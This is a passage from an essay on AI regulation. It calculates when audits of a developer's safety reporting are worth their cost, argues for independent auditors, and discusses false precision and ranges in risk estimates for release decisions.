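The same reasoning gives a value for checking a developer's claims. Suppose that a release would bring society $120 million in benefits and that the harm would cost $10 billion, so the benefits exceed the expected harm if the probability of harm is below 1.2%. If the developer is honest, the expected harm is $88 million and the net benefit is $32 million. If the developer withholds everything, the expected harm is $200 million, for a net loss of $80 million. Let *q* be the probability that the developer withholds everything.

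Without an audit, the regulator should approve the release if *q* is below 29% and refuse it if *q* is higher. Below 29%, an audit that always revealed the truth would be worth $80*q* million, because it would prevent some bad approvals. Above 29%, it would be worth $32(1 − *q*) million, because it would allow some good releases. The audit is worth the most, about $23 million, when *q* is 29%. It is worth little when the regulator already trusts or distrusts the company almost completely, at about $4 million if *q* is 5% and $3 million if *q* is 90%. An audit that costs $10 million is worthwhile only if *q* is between 12.5% and about 69%.

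A weaker audit can be worth much less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose an audit catches a dishonest developer half the time and never accuses an honest one. At *q* = 20%, the audit is worth $8 million, which is less than it costs. At *q* = 50%, it is worth nothing, because a developer that passes still has a one in three chance of being dishonest, and the regulator would refuse the release even after a pass.

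These figures leave out deterrence. A company that expects an audit has more reason to be honest from the start, so a regular programme of audits may be worth far more than a single audit considered alone. The figures also depend on the size of the harm. If the harm would cost $100 billion, with the same benefits and probabilities, the regulator should refuse even the honest developer, so an audit of the developer's honesty could not change the decision.

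### Who should choose the numbers

Touzet and colleagues describe one possible division of labour, in which regulators require developers to model the risks of their systems, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits chosen in advance. Developers have the technical knowledge to estimate how well their tests work. But if the limit is 1.2%, a developer has a reason to estimate its own withholding rate at below 29%, or to exaggerate how many dangers its tests find. The auditor or the regulator should therefore set the probabilities that describe the developer's conduct.

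That also requires an independent auditor. According to Ziosi and colleagues, studies of early AI audits found that the developer often chose and paid the auditor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. The remedies they list include public or pooled funding and a roster of auditors that the regulator manages and assigns in rotation. Without such measures, the same company could influence both the risk estimate and the judgement of whether it was fair.

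### The danger of false precision

A risk estimate of 1.34% looks far more precise than anyone's knowledge of how honest AI companies are. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can conceal uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, and Touzet and colleagues note that people give figures too much weight because they seem precise. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) decline to estimate the probability of extinction and instead ask for a separate argument for each step leading to it. This approach is sensible whether or not an assessment also uses numbers.

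But a regulator still has to approve a release or refuse it. A regulator that accepts a company's safety report at face value implicitly assumes a reporting rate of 100%, and writing that assumption down at least lets someone challenge it. Barrett and Baum, who left probabilities out of their own model, argue that great uncertainty is a reason to quantify carefully rather than not at all.

The analyst can answer much of the objection by using ranges. Suppose the chance of a dangerous capability is between 0.1 and 0.3, the chance of finding it between 0.5 and 0.9, the reporting rate between 0.1 and 0.9, the chance that mitigation works between 0.5 and 0.9, and the chance of harm between 0.03 and 0.3. The risk could then be anywhere from 0.08% to 8.8%. A release decision should not depend on whether an estimate this uncertain falls just below or just above 1.2%.

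The tree is more reliable for comparing policies. Moving from a silent developer to a fully honest one reduces the risk by a proportion equal to the chance of finding a danger multiplied by the chance that mitigation works. The chance of a dangerous capability and the chance of harm account for most of the uncertainty, but they cancel out of this proportion. With the same ranges, full honesty reduces the risk by 25% to 81%. Even the lower end may be enough to justify a cheap reporting rule.

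Ranges for the inputs do not account for mistakes in the tree's structure. For example, full honesty reduces the risk by 56% with the original numbers, but by only 27% after adding a branch in which silent developers fix half of what they find. Where experts disagree about a branch, an analyst can calculate the result with and without it and publish both.
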